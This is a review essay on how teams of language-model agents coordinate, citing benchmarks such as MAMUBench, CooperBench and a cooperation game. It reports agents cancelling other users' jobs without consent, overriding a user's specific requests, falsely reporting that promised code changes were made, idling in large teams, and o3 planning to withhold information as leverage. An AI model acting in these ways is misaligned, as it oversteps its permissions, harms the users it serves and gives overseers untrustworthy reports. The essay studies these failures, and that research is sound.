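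Even a valid, unambiguous deal may not be carried out. In TradeWar, Kong and colleagues had agents representing six imaginary countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's trade. Software turned each signed agreement into specific terms and rejected any that were impossible. It then simulated the resulting trade, and exporters that had promised more than they could produce had to ration supplies among their customers. Agents given only a prompt accepted 75% of proposals but scored 57.1 out of 100 on an index of economic health. Agents that also learned from the results of earlier deals accepted 85% and scored 68.8.

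The five kinds of agent that Kong and colleagues tested rank in the same order by agreement rate and by score, so the figures only partly support their conclusion that agreement is a poor guide to results. The agreement rate did understate some differences. Agents that remembered only the current game accepted 80% of proposals, nearly as many as the best agents, but were further behind on score, at 60.2. All of the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which also did badly in the other tests, so stronger models might make fewer promises they can't keep. For the parts order, the supplier's software could reserve the 400 parts when its agent makes a formal offer, so that the supplier's other agents cannot sell them before the buyer replies.

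## Putting one agent or one leader in charge

When a supplier has several agents selling from the same stock, reserving parts for each formal offer prevents two agents from selling the same parts. It doesn't settle which customer should get them when there aren't enough for everyone. Each agent has information only from its own customers, so the agents would have to compare those customers' needs and agree on priorities. The supplier could avoid this by having one agent handle every customer. With information from all of them, that agent could send parts to a buyer who is about to run out before one who has ten days' stock.

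People who favour this approach argue that much of the trouble between agents comes from dividing the work among them. One agent that serves everybody doesn't have to interpret other agents' messages, and no information gets lost in handoffs. It can also weigh all the requests together, which is hard for an agent that has received only one of them. People who want to keep their own agents can still give one agent the authority to set priorities and settle disputes.

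### One coordinator or an agent for each user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated groups of users who had different goals but drew on the same limited resource. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that served the whole group, with a team in which every user had their own agent. Agents on a team could message each other, except in "silent" teams. The study covers five models and 77 scenarios in four settings, and 74 of the scenarios make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

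In one setting, researchers share an overnight budget of tokens for running AI models. In the scenario in the table, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is only 100 million.

| Researcher | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the researcher tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 tests | 72 million | They are evidence for Monday's launch review, and every gap will raise a question. |
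| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | They are for the final version of a paper, and the later ones add less. |
| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as you need. |
| Rosa | A build in two stages | 90 million | Friday would be fine. |

A sensible plan would be to run all of Nadia's jobs and the first five of Viktor's, which together need 99 million tokens. But all 92 jobs start automatically, and most take about 15 hours. If nobody intervenes, they use up the budget in a little over five hours, before most can finish. The agents therefore have to pause or cancel some jobs early, and the software lets any agent do this to any job, including another user's. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible value.

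Across 25 such scenarios with 4, 8 or 16 researchers, coordinators running on Claude Opus 5 averaged 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for teams that could exchange messages and 7% for silent teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. Paliskara and colleagues also had one agent run all the jobs for a single owner, and it too did better than teams of eight and sixteen.

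In another setting, four agents had to get bug fixes into a software release before a deadline while sharing one or two machines for testing. With Opus 5, teams delivered 81% of the achievable value and the coordinator delivered 92%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 93%. In a third setting, a group placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one member had a specific request, such as paying more than an even share so that the others paid less. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

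The last setting is a fully booked clinic that receives calls from urgent patients. To fit one in, an agent has to take a routine patient's slot and find that patient a new time. In half the scenarios, each urgent patient gives all the relevant facts in one call. In the rest, the facts arrive over two to five calls, so different agents may have different facts. The table shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

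| Model | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: team | Scattered facts: coordinator | Scattered facts: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Scattering the facts hurt most teams badly, but missing information wasn't the only problem. In 80% of the scattered-facts cases where Opus 5's team failed an urgent patient, some agent had every relevant fact by the end. The team often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Messaging didn't necessarily help either. Opus 5 teams that could read shared patient notes but not send messages succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams that could do both.

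### Stalling, overriding and making things up

In the token-budget setting, agents in larger teams often did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted during the night, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Doing nothing is costly here because every job keeps running until the money is gone.

The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, since at least one agent was cutting spending. A good group score can therefore hide the fact that one user's agent cancelled another user's work.

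In the group orders and bookings, 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, included at least one edit that went against the user's specific request, such as adding an item the user had declined. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, including those in its own runs, and nobody checked its judgments against a person's. Paliskara and colleagues don't say that these edits or unsupported claims caused the poor results.

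Unread messages are a more likely cause. The agent that placed the order was sent the request in at least 94% of runs, but had it in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Teams honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when that agent had seen it, and 19% to 36% of the time when it hadn't.

### When a leader helps

Paliskara and colleagues tried different fixes in each setting, using only the two Claude models. For the token budget, they added a leader with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the leader could change jobs, while in others it could only advise. Every version beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the leader also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources they used, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

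Some of the leader's advantage in that comparison may come from clearer instructions. The leader was told to spend the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told, "Do your best for everyone."

The software release suggests that a team may need clear priorities more than it needs a leader, though someone still had to have the authority to set those priorities. When everyone knew the release manager's order of priority and a leader dropped the least important fix, teams delivered 97% of the achievable value, more than the coordinator did. Opus 5 agents who knew the order did about as well without the leader, and so did Sonnet 5 agents who were also told to drop the least important fix.

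In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate without a coordinator. The most successful set told agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on facts from any caller, and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Coordinators without these instructions reached 84.3% and 74.2%, respectively.

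Having a leader made no difference to the group orders and bookings. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which a team had failed to honour the request and measured how often the team succeeded on the rerun.

| Change before the rerun | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| An agent cannot place the order until it has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
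| The same block, plus notes on items and users' acknowledgements | 78.9% | 72.0% |

A leader who hasn't read the messages can get the order wrong as easily as anyone else. Blocking the wrong order addresses this directly and doesn't require the agents to agree on who is in charge.

### Several principals, one agent

A coordinator doesn't have to negotiate with other agents, but it takes on the conflicts between its users. It must decide whose request comes first, and it may learn things from one user that it should not tell another. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe its task as choosing the action a that maximises

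Σ wᵢ · Uᵢ(a)

Uᵢ(a) is how good action a is for user i, and wᵢ is the priority that user receives. The agent may choose only from actions that respect everyone's permissions. Someone has to set the priorities, because the formula doesn't supply them.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on three kinds of task. In the first, a chief executive tells the agent to halt work on a new model, while an engineer tells it to continue and post updates on a personal blog. The agent must decide which requests to follow and carry them out. In the second, the agent guards a salary database that the head of human resources is allowed to consult but an engineer is not, and some users pretend to have permission. In the third, it arranges a meeting among people who may reveal their availability only gradually. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models.

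| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Helping authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |

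GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed a secret, but it also failed to help many people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem. GLM-5.3 did well on both, so the trade-off is avoidable, but it still failed to arrange one meeting in five.

Agents also kept secrets less reliably as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A shared agent might deal with the same people for months, so passing a single test of discretion is weak evidence of how well it will keep secrets over time. Conflict between users also made agents worse at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2% correctly when the users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted.

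These tests had a right answer because Yang and colleagues assigned each user a level of authority and settled conflicts in favor of the user with more. That may suit a company, although they warn against treating seniority as the rule in practice and want authority to come from explicit policies that users can contest. A buyer and a supplier have no common boss, so before one agent could serve both, they would have to agree on how much weight to give each side, which is much the same as negotiating the deal.

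### When a team does better than one agent

If all the agents work for the same principal, the question is whether a team gets better results than one agent for the money, and the answers differ widely. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. An earlier version, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the results for each type of task. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested whether an agent builds better web applications if it can delegate parts of the work to up to five helpers.

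Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, studied teams without a leader, in which every member worked on the same problem and posted results to a shared log. They compared each team's result with the best result from the same number of agents working separately, which is harder to beat than one agent's result.

| Study | Task | Without a team | With a team | Team's resources |
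|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Same budget |
| Kim and colleagues | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | Same budget |
| Vals AI | Web applications, GPT 6 Sol | 77.6% | 84.9% | 2.5 times the cost |
| Vals AI | Web applications, Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.5% | 91.2% | 2.2 times the cost |
| Park and colleagues | Unfamiliar computer games, five agents | 2.2% | 8.0% | Nearly twice the tokens |

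(The first four rows are for teams with a leader, and the Vals AI rows are for medium reasoning effort.)

Whether extra agents help depends largely on whether the work divides naturally. A financial analyst can look into several sources at once, so extra agents cover more ground. Crafting a wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, putting the blocks in place, and crafting, in that order. One team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The team used up its budget on messages about a job that one agent could finish in three turns. Coding can have the same problem, and Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

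A team also needs room to improve on what one agent can do. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents rarely helped once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45% of the tasks. This rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of the configurations they used to check it. Opus 5.5 fits the rule, since it already scored over 90% alone, but GPT 6 Sol gained 7.3 points from a team despite scoring 77.6% alone. This may be because Vals AI let the team spend more, while Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed. A single Sol agent also improved with more reasoning effort, scoring 89.0% at the maximum setting, but it cost $4.82 per application, compared with $3.07 for the medium-effort team.

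Communication helps more when agents can tell which of their ideas work. In the games that Park and colleagues used, clearing a level shows that an agent has understood something, and the others can build on it. In one game, all 64 separate attempts failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. It would take 33 separate agents to match a five-agent team's overall success rate. On Terminal-Bench, where the feedback may not show which partial solution is better, two agents working together did no better than two separate attempts. The advantage also disappeared when five agents had to share one agent's budget, because none could explore far enough to find anything worth sharing.

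Most of these gains come with higher costs. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found that teams with a leader beat single agents at rebuilding software but cost three to seven times as much. A leader that used its helpers only to explore and plan did as well as one that used them throughout, and cost half as much. The agents in this test had to discover how a program behaved by trying it, so there was a lot to explore. On another test, which supplied the layout of the code, helpers were most useful for writing the code.

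A leader can also make a team perform worse. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues compared teams of equals with teams in which a manager assigned the work. On all three tasks they report, the managed teams did worse than both the teams of equals and agents working separately. On a hydrogeology problem, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team of equals scored 76.5. Workers in the managed teams could share findings only through the manager, and they had to wait for the manager.

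This doesn't contradict the success of the leaders in MAMUBench. The agents there had to ration a budget, so someone had to refuse requests. Wang and colleagues' agents had the same goal and needed to exchange discoveries, which is faster without an intermediary. The MAMUBench leaders also left the other agents free to message each other.

### The case for separate agents

Rivals usually aren't willing to use a shared coordinator, though many people who want separate agents would accept that one does better when everyone is willing. A buyer wants an agent that will protect its price limit and hold its position under pressure. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) treats this as a basic part of representing someone. The supplier's agent can't do that for the buyer. An agent run by a third party might, but both companies would have to trust whoever runs it.

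A coordinator also depends on what people tell it. Rosa volunteered that Friday would be fine, so the coordinator could postpone her jobs. If she learned that it always favoured urgent work, she would have a reason to call her next job urgent too. MAMUBench doesn't test this, because its users don't change their requests based on how the agents treat them. Its results therefore apply best to colleagues who are reasonably honest with each other, and least to companies bargaining over a price.

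Separate agents also make it easier to keep secrets. The supplier's agent can't reveal the buyer's price limit if it never learns it, but a shared agent knows the limit and has to keep it from the supplier in every conversation. The privacy scores that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that some models would eventually reveal it.

One agent's mistake can affect everyone it serves. If a coordinator misjudges the token budget, every researcher loses that night's jobs. Keeping groups separate can also improve results. Wang and colleagues compared ten separate teams of ten agents with one team of 100 on four tasks, and on each task the best result from the ten teams beat the large team's best by 8% to 30%. Agents in a team copy each other's ideas, so a large team tends to settle on one approach, while separate teams can try several.

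However, keeping agents separate doesn't automatically stop mistakes from spreading. On Kim and colleagues' estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, agents that worked independently scored 17.2 and teams with a central check scored 4.4, though their final results differed much less. A central check is easiest to arrange when all the agents have the same owner, but companies that keep their own agents can still agree to limited checks. For example, a buyer and a supplier could use a platform that accepts an order only after both agents have read their latest messages, and neither would have to reveal its price limit to the other.

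## Do agent teams fail from misunderstanding or from conflict?

Suppose a supplier's agent ships 400 parts by plane when a truck would have been good enough. The agent may have misread the order, in which case clearer wording or a question would have prevented the mistake. It may have understood the order but chosen the plane to earn a rush fee, in which case the buyer needs better rules for the deal. Or it may have understood the order and promised the truck, but failed to reserve space before the truck filled up, which neither clearer wording nor better rules would have prevented.

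The unreserved truck is an example of mismatched actions. The agents understand each other and have compatible goals, but their actions don't fit together. To find out which of these problems makes teams fail, researchers have read logs of failed runs and, more recently, changed one thing at a time and measured the effect.

### The Berkeley taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known count of team failures. It covers 1,642 traces, or logs of complete runs, from seven systems that divide work among language-model agents. Six experts read 150 of the traces and sorted the failures into 14 modes. On a test set of 15 traces, the experts' labels agreed with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set. Its kappa with the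 experts was 0.77.

About 44% of the labels are for flaws in the system's design, such as agents repeating steps or ignoring their instructions, and about 24% are for failures to check the result. The remaining 32% are for "inter-agent misalignment", which covers six failure modes.

| Failure mode | What happens | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent does something other than what its own reasoning called for | 13.2% |
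| Task derailment | An agent drifts away from its task | 7.4% |
| Failure to ask | An agent goes ahead although its instructions are unclear | 6.8% |
| Conversation reset | An agent restarts the conversation for no good reason | 2.2% |
| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| Withholding | An agent doesn't pass on a relevant fact | 0.8% |

The 32% overstates the share of failures due to misunderstanding, because its largest mode concerns an agent's own reasoning and action and could happen to an agent working alone. Failing to ask, ignoring input and withholding facts together account for less than 10% of failures. None of the 14 modes is a conflict of goals. Each system worked for a single user, so its agents had little reason to develop conflicting goals.

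The percentages are also shares of labels, not of runs, and one run can have several labels. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reports that 62.1% of the 330 traces from ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, have at least one misalignment label. The same paper notes that 597 of the Berkeley traces come from AG2, a system whose logs hardly ever show one agent handing over to another. Another 30 come from a system with only one agent. Misunderstandings between agents would be hard to see in these logs.

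Most later studies relabel the Berkeley traces instead of collecting comparable new ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the same percentages for its own runs, but these appear to repeat the Berkeley figures rather than come from an independent count. For *MASIF* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro searched 1,828 traces, 1,048 of them from Berkeley, for failures that leave no error message. Two people audited 45 of these traces and found 21 failures that the model had missed. Only five of the 21 were found by both people, so human readers miss many failures too. *EAIR* (2026) reports auditing 100 of the Berkeley traces from scratch, ignoring the original labels because a model had assigned them.

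*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies the taxonomy to new runs, in which an agent can consult a stronger model. If an outside rule decided when agents received advice, they often ignored it on a set of programming tasks, but did so much less on a set of customer-service tasks. The share of failures due to misalignment therefore depends on the work and on how much the agents communicate, since an agent that receives no messages can't ignore any. The 32% comes from seven systems as they were in 2025, so it is weak evidence about agent teams in general.

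Clear misunderstandings about a partner are also scarce in this data. *ToMAS* (2026) describes a search through traces with misalignment labels for cases that depended on what a partner knew or was doing. The search found only 39 clean cases, although MetaGPT, another simulated software company, alone supplied 217 of the traces.

### Two coding agents with compatible goals

A more direct test is to give agents compatible goals and see whether they can work together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 652 coding tasks built from 12 open-source projects. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. For example, one might change how the program saves images while the other adds a backup to the same step. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but the two can message each other at any time in ordinary language.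 Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

The features overlap, so careless agents will interfere with each other's work. But Khatua and colleagues wrote a combined version of every set of features and checked that it passed all the tests, so every task was possible.

The best pairs, running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in only about 25% of the tasks. A single agent building both features succeeded about twice as often, and the gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. On a selection of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

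Khatua and colleagues then stopped the agents from sending messages, and success hardly changed. The agents had spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. These helped most of the models avoid merge conflicts, in which two agents have changed the same lines in different ways, but didn't lead to more working programs.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build. The agents were fairly good at agreeing where to edit. Pairs had a merge conflict 29.4% of the time when an agent stated a plan in its first message, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific lines and files more often. But changes on different lines can still be incompatible. In one case, two agents carefully agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed what parameter values their code should use. Their edits merged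 without conflict, but the combined program failed.

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs themselves and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share of the 50 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent announces the code it will add, and its partner carries on as if that code won't exist. |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promises to add a check at certain lines and later reports that it has, but the check isn't there. |
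| Communication | 26% | An agent asks, "Which approach would you prefer?" and gets no answer. |

Better messages would mainly help with the communication failures. In the expectation failures, the partner had received the information and didn't use it. It is hard to tell from a log whether the partner misunderstood the message or understood it and didn't act on it. Language models also fail in the second way when they answer questions about a teammate correctly and then ignore the answer. Teams in the MAMUBench clinic also failed urgent patients even when one agent had all the relevant facts. The commitment failures are mismatched actions, since both agents knew what one of them had promised.

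None of the three causes is a conflict of goals, but the tasks left little room for one. Goals could still conflict because each agent had to get its own feature into the final program. Stanford HAI quotes an exchange in which one agent warns its partner that adding both agents' code to the partner's copy will cause a merge conflict. The partner replies that it will add the complete section, including both. The messages don't show whether the partner may have misunderstood the warning or cared more about finishing its own feature.

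Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem. Models learn to distrust claims they cannot check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent working on a separate copy of the code cannot check what its partner says it has done. If their suspicion is right, agents should do much better when they can see each other's work.

### Seeing the partner's code

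In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) tested several ways of organising the work on 50 pairs of features, using GPT-5.5, a newer model. A companion CooperBench (2026) report covers most of these arrangements on the full set of tasks. Some agents shared a repository from which each could fetch the other's latest code.

| Arrangement | Success on 50 pairs | Success on the full set |
|---|---|---|
| One agent builds both features | 51% | 56% |
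| Two equals with separate copies | 27% | – |
| Two equals with a shared repository | 56% | 51% |
| A leader and a member with shared notes and a task list | 62% | 61% |

Even with the newer model, pairs working in separate copies did only about half as well as one agent. A shared repository raised their success from 27% to 56%. Scores on the 50 pairs vary by about seven points from run to run, so the smaller differences in that column are unreliable, but this rise is far too large to be noise. It fits the idea that agents fail because they can't see what their partners have done. However, a shared repository also lets an agent test the combined program before finishing, which may explain some of the improvement.

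Formal messages made little difference. The led teams scored 61% on the full set when they could use a small protocol of standard requests and replies, and 62% without it. Shared notes seemed to matter much more. On the 50 pairs, removing them reduced successes from 31 to 15, although four of the runs without notes produced no result.

Most of the remaining failures happened when the agents' work was combined. Among pairs that shared a repository, 72% of the failures were programs that wouldn't load, so no test could run. In a version of the led team with different agent software, the most common failures were changes that merged cleanly as text but broke the program. For instance, both agents might have written their own version of the same helper function. These failures still come from agents not agreeing on what to build.

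Small gains from better coordination need careful checking. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compares ways of sharing experience between agents over two attempts at 100 tasks. On the first attempt the agents had nothing to share yet, so the methods should have scored the same, but one gap was large enough to look statistically significant. In a second run, no gap was larger than three points.

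Some of the tasks are also faulty. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, excluded 183 of the 652 as broken, leaving 469. On 47 tasks where every arrangement used the same model, an ordinary pair of equals still did worse than a single agent, which succeeded 26 times.

Pairs using Du and colleagues' own system, Relic, succeeded 28 times on the same 47 tasks, and in 79% of the 469. When agents in Relic keep running into the same problem, they propose rules, such as requiring a review of any change to shared code. Once the team adopts a rule, software enforces it. To test whether enforcement mattered, Du and colleagues gave rules from earlier projects to new agents working on a new product. The new agents' programs passed 25.4% of the checks on their behaviour without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read them, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. Both groups with rules had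 the same text, so the improvement from 34.6% to 41.2% can't have come from a better explanation.

### Unable or unwilling to help

An agent that doesn't answer a question may not know how to help, or may be unwilling to. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game designed to separate the two. Ten copies of the same model play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public list shows which agent holds each piece. Asking for or sending information carries no penalty, and the sender keeps its own copy.

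Yadav and colleagues told all the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue, but an agent earned money only from tasks it completed itself. It therefore neither gained nor lost by helping another agent. Agents that asked for everything they needed, answered every request and submitted their tasks promptly would complete about 204 tasks.

Yadav and colleagues then automated each half of the exchange separately. In one version, software made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them and submit finished tasks, so a low score suggests that they weren't willing to share. In the other, software answered every request and the agents only had to ask and submit, so a low score suggests that they weren't able to do the work. The table gives results for six of the eight models, as a share of the maximum score.

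| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily but was bad at asking and submitting, whereas o3 could do the work very well but didn't share. The notes that the agents wrote before acting support this reading of o3. In 39.3% of its notes, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never planned this in their notes. The o3 agents behaved as if they had conflicting goals, although nobody had given them any.

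The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. When the agents did everything themselves, they answered 95% of requests, which doesn't suggest unwillingness. When the software sent requests automatically, dozens every round, their score fell from 50% to 17%. The agents may have struggled with the volume or seen the exchange differently, so a low score in that version isn't enough to show that agents don't want to help.

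Yadav and colleagues also tried three remedies. Paying agents a small bonus for each piece they shared almost tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum, as one would expect if o3 had been unwilling to share. But a plain instruction to ask for what you need, send what others ask for, and submit at once raised o3's output by 83% without changing anybody's earnings. Some of o3's withholding may therefore have come from misreading what "cooperate" meant. Hiding the other agents' earnings more than doubled the output of GPT-4.1-mini but cut that of Claude Sonnet 4 by 15%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the method would work as well with newer ones.

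### Agents that think alike

Agents can also fail because they all reach the same sensible conclusion. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and a last chance to run it on one of two servers. Server A had room for six jobs and server B for two. An outdated status report listed A as unavailable, but every agent also saw a record showing that A had just completed a job. The agents couldn't talk to each other.

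The group could have completed eight jobs by sending two to B and the rest to A. But with Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, all nine agents chose A every time, so they completed only six. Two other models did almost the same. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to B and did even worse.

The agents interpreted the record correctly, so misunderstanding doesn't explain this. Selfishness doesn't explain it either, although each agent had been told to complete only its own job. If the other eight choose A, a selfish agent would choose B, because B is certain to succeed and A has only a two-in-three chance. Telling Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that nine jobs were waiting made no difference.

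The cause was that the agents were the same model with the same input. If each had independently chosen A with a probability of 0.74, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. Ezaki and colleagues tested this explanation by showing each agent a number without saying what it was for. All nine agents saw the same number in some groups, and each saw a different number in others. Across all the groups, each number appeared equally often in both conditions.

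| What the agents saw | Jobs completed, GPT-6.1 Sol | Jobs completed, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| The same number for the whole group | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| A different number for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

Sol agents chose A about as often with shared numbers (160 times out of 216) as with different ones (158 times). The improvement came entirely from agents in the same group making different choices. Different numbers helped two other models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, little or not at all, so developers can't rely on this remedy without testing it.

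The problem remains even when agents share a goal. Ezaki and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the whole group would lose if the wrong number of agents took part. Agents that saw the same identifier still all made the same choice, and private random numbers again helped.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar behaviour in less artificial settings. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half built one of two kinds of program, even though they could have discussed their plans. Agents that shared a job queue and had no other way to coordinate flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system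 accepted 117.

Sharing more information can make this worse, because it makes the agents more alike. When Ezaki and colleagues reduced server A's capacity to three jobs, showing Luna agents the record of A's success lowered the number of completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75, because more jobs went to A than it could handle.

The Berkeley taxonomy has no category for such collisions, perhaps because its data contain so few. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports finding no instances of one kind of clash over shared data in 600 Berkeley traces. The agents in those traces mostly took turns in a conversation, so the traces lack some problems that a team will have when its agents act at the same time.

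### Testing for causes

A label records what a reader saw go wrong in a run, but the run might have failed even without that problem. Khatua and colleagues also read only 50 runs. Even if every label is right, the true share of expectation failures could plausibly be from 29% to 56%, and the share of communication failures from 16% to 40%, so communication failures could be more common.

Using a model to label more runs reduces that uncertainty but not the errors of judgement. *MAESTRO* (2026) finds that different models attribute the same failures to different causes. It also finds that about 75% of failures are silent, meaning that the run ends normally with a plausible but useless answer, so the labelling model has little evidence of what went wrong. Studies that read only failed runs also can't show whether a fault that appears in most failures is just as common in successes. *Understanding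 Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only failed runs, though it allows several labels per run because causes interact.

When a run can fail for more than one reason, it is hard to say what share of failures each cause accounts for. Suppose a team has a 30% chance of a serious misunderstanding, a 20% chance of a conflict and a 40% chance of mismatched actions, all independent, and that any one of them ruins the run. The team will succeed 34% of the time. Preventing misunderstandings would raise this to 48%, preventing conflicts to 42%, and preventing mismatched actions to 56%. But about a third of the failures have more than one cause, so fixing only one would not save those runs. Anyone who has to label each of them with a single cause will overstate how much fixing that cause would help.

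Experiments avoid this problem by changing a possible cause and measuring the effect on success. So far, they suggest that mismatched actions are a larger problem than misunderstanding for agents with compatible goals. Letting coding agents talk barely affected their success, while letting them see each other's code doubled it. Enforcing a rule helped agents that could already read it, and different numbers helped agents that had already drawn the right conclusion. Misunderstanding still matters, particularly when agents never discuss what to build or go ahead without asking about missing information. Conflict is harder to judge because these tests mostly left it out, but it can ruin a team's work, as when agents with incompatible orders sabotage one another.

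A better experiment would vary all three causes in the same tasks, with two versions of each condition. The working part of CooperBench would be a good starting point.

| Possible cause | Version with the problem | Version without it |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Each agent sees only its own feature. | Both agents see a correct description of both features and how they must fit together. |
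| Conflict | Each agent earns a reward for its own feature, even if the other fails. | Both agents earn a reward only if both features work. |
| Mismatched actions | Agents work on separate copies and report their own progress. | Software shows each agent the other's code, assigns different roles and checks promised changes. |

This gives eight combinations. Trying each of the 469 tasks once in every combination would take 3,752 runs, enough to detect an effect of about five percentage points for each cause. The experiment would also show whether one remedy works only in combination with another. For example, a full description of both features may not help agents much if they don't keep their promises. Giving the same tasks to a single agent would show how many failures happen because the coding is difficult.

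The same runs could test how far to trust labels. Readers could label the failures without knowing which of the eight combinations each came from, and researchers could compare the labels with the measured effect of each remedy. *Aegis* (2025) describes 9,533 runs in which researchers planted known faults from the Berkeley taxonomy. People who didn't know which fault a run contained identified it with a kappa of 0.81, so careful readers can recognise planted faults. Faults that arise naturally are probably less obvious and may come several at a time.

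## Do more capable models coordinate better?

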